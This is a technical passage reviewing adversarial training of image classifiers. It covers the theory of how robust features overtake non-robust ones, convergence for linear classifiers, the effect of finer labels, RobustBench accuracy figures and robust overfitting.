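The inner maximization finds the most damaging permitted change to each example, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting loss. An adversarial loss below (ln 2)/n guarantees that the network classifies every training example correctly under every permitted change, just as an ordinary training loss below (ln 2)/n guarantees perfect training accuracy.

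Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with an attack. The gradient-sign method takes a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and returns to the permitted region after each one. With ten attack steps, each weight update needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

An attacker that maximises cross-entropy can also miss changes that flip the prediction. Suppose there are ten classes and the correct logit is 1. Raising the nine other logits to 0.99 gives a loss of 2.29 but leaves the prediction correct. Raising a single wrong logit to 1.1 and pushing the rest far down gives a loss of only 0.74 but flips the prediction. The attacker would pick the first change because its loss is higher, even though only the second causes an error. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) therefore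 has the attacker maximise the amount by which a wrong logit exceeds the correct one, while the network still minimises a surrogate loss.

### How robust features overtake non-robust ones

Li and Li analysed adversarial training on their patch data, where standard training learns the weak, dense features and neglects the strong, sparse ones. Each round has two steps:

X̃ = X − clip_ε(η̃ ∇_X F_y(X))

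w ← w − η ∇_w L(X̃, y)

The first step changes the input by a single gradient step, clipped to the budget ε, to lower the correct class's score. The second updates the weights with an ordinary gradient step on the altered examples.

The growth laws for standard training still apply, with each feature's strength reduced by what the attack removes. Suppose the attack removes a from the strong patch and b from each weak one. In the earlier simulation, with strengths 2 and 1 and ε = 1.2, the robust coefficient A and the non-robust coefficient B then follow

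A′ = c(2 − a)³A²

B′ = 15c(1 − b)³B²

At first both coefficients are small, so the input gradient is small and the attack removes little. The factors are close to 8 and 15, and the non-robust feature grows faster, as in standard training. But the attack gets stronger as the filters grow. If we ignore noise, a single dominant filter gives b = 1,000B³ at the simulation's attack step of 1,000. As B approaches 0.1, the attack cancels the weak feature completely and B stops growing. A clean image then has a correct-class score of only 0.005, but this is still enough to classify it correctly.

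The attack can remove at most 1.2 from the strong patch, so at least 0.8 remains. The factor for A falls from 8 to 0.512 but stays above zero, so the robust feature keeps growing and eventually overtakes the other.

The simulation followed this pattern. For about 150 epochs, the network mostly learned non-robust features, and its accuracy was 100% on clean test data and 0% under attack. The non-robust coefficients then levelled off, while the robust coefficients and the accuracy under attack began to rise. No classifier can be fully robust on this data, so the run confirms only that the network shifts from learning non-robust features to learning robust ones.

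Theorem 4.4 is the general result. For a large enough patch dimension d, after a number of steps polynomial in d divided by the step size, the network classifies every training example correctly under every permitted change. Its adversarial error on new examples tends to zero as d grows, and it classifies almost all of them correctly from the robust features alone.

Li and Li's guarantee of robustness to every permitted change is hard to accept as stated, because a robust minimum on this kind of data needs filter biases, which their network lacks. This problem does not affect their explanation of why learning of the non-robust feature stalls.

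Li and Li repeated the test they had used for standard training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They found that adversarial training weakened the learning of non-robust features and strengthened the learning of robust ones. Their theory covers only a two-layer network and a one-step attack, and they leave deeper networks and PGD to future work.

### Linear classifiers and large steps

Adversarial training still leaves many minima to choose from. For a linear classifier, theory can identify the one that gradient descent approaches, because the inner maximum has a formula. Under l-infinity attacks, the loss on an example becomes

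log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁))

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, proved that gradient descent on this loss converges in direction to the classifier with the largest l2 margin on the attacked examples. The data must remain linearly separable under attack, but any constant step size will do. An earlier proof by Li, Fang and colleagues (2020) needed steps exponentially small in the square root of the dimension, which for a CIFAR-10 image means about 10⁻²⁴ if the constants are 1.

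For the points (1, 0.5), labelled +1, and (−1, −0.5), labelled −1, the limit depends on the budget as follows.

| Budget ε | Limit direction | l2 radius | l-infinity radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (standard training) | (1, 0.5) | 1.118 | 0.833 |
| 0.25 | (1, 0.33) | 1.107 | 0.875 |
| 0.5 or more, but below 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

Once the budget reaches 0.5, the second coordinate gets no weight, because an attacker can cancel it. This is the linear version of the stalled feature in the patch model. The effect is much larger in the earlier example with one coordinate of 1 and 10,000 coordinates of 0.01. There, standard training gives an l-infinity radius of 0.020, and a budget of 0.005 raises it only to 0.029. A budget of 0.01 removes the weight from all the weak coordinates and raises the radius to 1.

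With l2 attacks, the weights approach the same direction under standard and adversarial training, because the penalty ε‖w‖₂ subtracts the same amount from every normalised margin. Li and Li therefore argue that such linear models cannot explain why adversarial training is needed in practice.

Convergence is as slow as in standard training. The distance to the limit direction shrinks like (ln ln t)/ln t, and Feng and Paudice give a dataset on which it shrinks no faster. Large steps also do not give the speedup they can give in standard logistic regression, where a suitable step size makes the loss fall roughly like 1/T² over T steps. For any number of steps T above 64/ε, with ε below 2, there is a dataset on which the adversarial loss after T steps is above a fixed positive constant, whatever the step size.

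That dataset is a single example with one coordinate of 2 and q² coordinates of 1/q, where q = 4T². The best classifier ignores the small coordinates, but gradient descent from zero gives each of them a little weight in its first step, and the attacker exploits all of them together. For ε = 1, T = 100 and a step size of 1, the first update raises the loss from 0.69 to about 20,000. Afterwards the small weights keep changing sign. The example needs 1.6 billion dimensions, so it is stronger evidence of a limit on general theorems than of a problem with images. On any fixed dataset, the loss still falls roughly like 1/t.

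All these theorems concern a linear model. Feng and Paudice study non-linear networks through experiments and a toy model. They trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and squared loss. Standard training usually reached the edge of stability and stayed there. In adversarial training, the sharpness rose at first, then oscillated and gradually declined. Random changes to the images did not have this effect.

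The toy model is a predictor f(z) = y(x + z) with weights x and y, trained to output 0 at z = 0. Under standard training, every point with x = 0 or y = 0 is a minimum. If an attacker may shift z, only the points with y = 0 remain minima, because there the output does not depend on the input. From the starting points analysed, standard gradient descent ends at x = 0 with a non-zero y, which is not a minimum of the adversarial objective. This is regression on one example, so it illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence about which robust minimum a real classifier reaches.

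### More detailed labels

Finer labels also change the objective, without any attack during training. Li and colleagues proved that on clustered data, gradient descent with cluster labels reaches a network with a robust radius of order √d instead of one whose neurons point along class averages. Suppose each class has five clusters and every neuron for the first class points along the class average. The network then gives all five clusters the same probability, and the loss on their examples cannot fall below ln 5 ≈ 1.61. The averaging network is therefore no longer a global minimum, as it was with two labels.

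Other non-robust global minima remain, so the theorem still depends on the path that gradient descent takes from small random weights. It guarantees correct answers on almost all new examples under changes of length up to √d/10, but its conditions are extreme. With all constants set to 1, they imply at least k²⁸ steps for k clusters, or 10²⁸ for ten clusters, while the simulations needed only 100 steps.

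Li and colleagues also compared training on cluster labels with adversarial training, using ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions. The adversarially trained network had ten times as many neurons and did best with an l2 training budget of 40, close to half the distance between two cluster centres (39). Its neurons moved towards representing one cluster each, though less clearly than with cluster labels, and it was slightly less robust than the network trained on those labels. In two-class training, the neurons still learned averages when the training set grew from 1,000 to 50,000 examples. This averaging depended on a small learning rate and small initial weights, but that comparison covered only the neurons' directions, not robustness.

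On MNIST and CIFAR-10, ten-class labels also helped against l-infinity attacks. Li and colleagues also cite two studies in which labels for the parts of an object made image classifiers more robust. Such labels can be used only where someone can identify the relevant groups or parts, and the experiments do not show that these labels could replace adversarial training on large image datasets.

### Robust accuracy in practice

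RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended models with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The table shows the most robust model in each category of Bunzel's July 2026 comparison. The last column shows the average drop in clean accuracy, in percentage points, for all robust models in the category compared with standard models of the same or a related architecture.

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Average clean cost |
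| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.3 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 75.1 | 44.8 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 78.8 | 62.1 | 8.5 |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, and its drop in accuracy and remaining errors are both much larger. About half the architecture matches are approximate. With exact matches only, the drop shrinks to 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and stays the same on ImageNet. The ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR budget, so the two rows are not directly comparable. All the models on the leaderboard date from 2024 or earlier.

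Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 came from scale. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.7% on clean images by training a large network, WideResNet-94-16, on 500 million samples, equivalent to 10,000 passes over the original training set. Most of the samples were synthetic. The current leader uses the same architecture, with an extra step after training to make its internal features sparser.

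A smaller network can be a better use of compute than a larger one. In the same study, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6% accuracy under attack, about a percentage point more than the previous best model, which had 267 million parameters, and it used less than a third of the compute. Another model reached 71.7% after training on synthetic images alone.

Smaller-scale results are far lower. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), a WideResNet-34-10 with a recent add-on defence correctly classified 86.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 60.4% under a one-step attack, but only 48% to 53% under stronger attacks.

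### Robustness on the training set and on new data

The adversarial objective constrains the network only around its training examples. For instance, the earlier network with one neuron per example is robust around all of them but makes no prediction on a new random input.

*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) measures the problem by the robust generalisation gap, the accuracy under attack on the training set minus that on the test set. In many runs the gap widens during training. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), test robustness on CIFAR-10 peaks at some epoch and then declines while the robust error on the training set keeps falling, a pattern called robust overfitting. The weights with the best test robustness are therefore not the closest to a minimum of the adversarial loss, and many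 researchers keep the checkpoint from the peak.

The effect is strong at a training budget of 8/255 and much weaker at 2/255. A linear example suggests one reason. Suppose each input is the sum of a robust feature of length 1, whose sign matches the label, and a noise vector. There are 25 training examples in a very high-dimensional space, and their noise vectors have length 10 and are perpendicular to the feature and to each other.

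| Linear classifier | l2 radius on training examples | l2 radius on a typical new example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses only the feature | 1 | 1 |
| Largest margin on the training set | 2.24 | 0.45 |

The second classifier adds a small multiple of each training example's noise to its weights, which moves the training examples away from the boundary. The memorised noise adds almost nothing to the score of a clean new example, so the prediction stays correct, but it gives an attacker extra directions in which to perturb the input. When the attack budget in training is 0.9, a linear classifier can fit the attacked training set using the feature alone, but at 1.5 it can do so only by memorising noise.

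Measurements on trained networks agree with this account. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compared networks at their peak robustness with the same networks at the end of training. On the test images where they had lost robustness in between, the networks still classified clean versions accurately, but their accuracy collapsed as the attack grew stronger. The paper's explanation is that the network keeps the robust feature but also memorises noise that an attacker can use.

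*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* instead attributes robust overfitting to the training objective, because the cross-entropy attack does not target errors directly. The overfitting disappeared in its experiments with a modified attack. The two explanations are compatible, since a different attack could change how much noise the network memorises. However, the modified attack does not remove the shortage of information about new inputs. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites proofs that robust learning can need far more labelled data than ordinary learning, even for simple data. This is consistent with the CIFAR-10 results, where the best models were trained on thousands of times more images than the original dataset contains.
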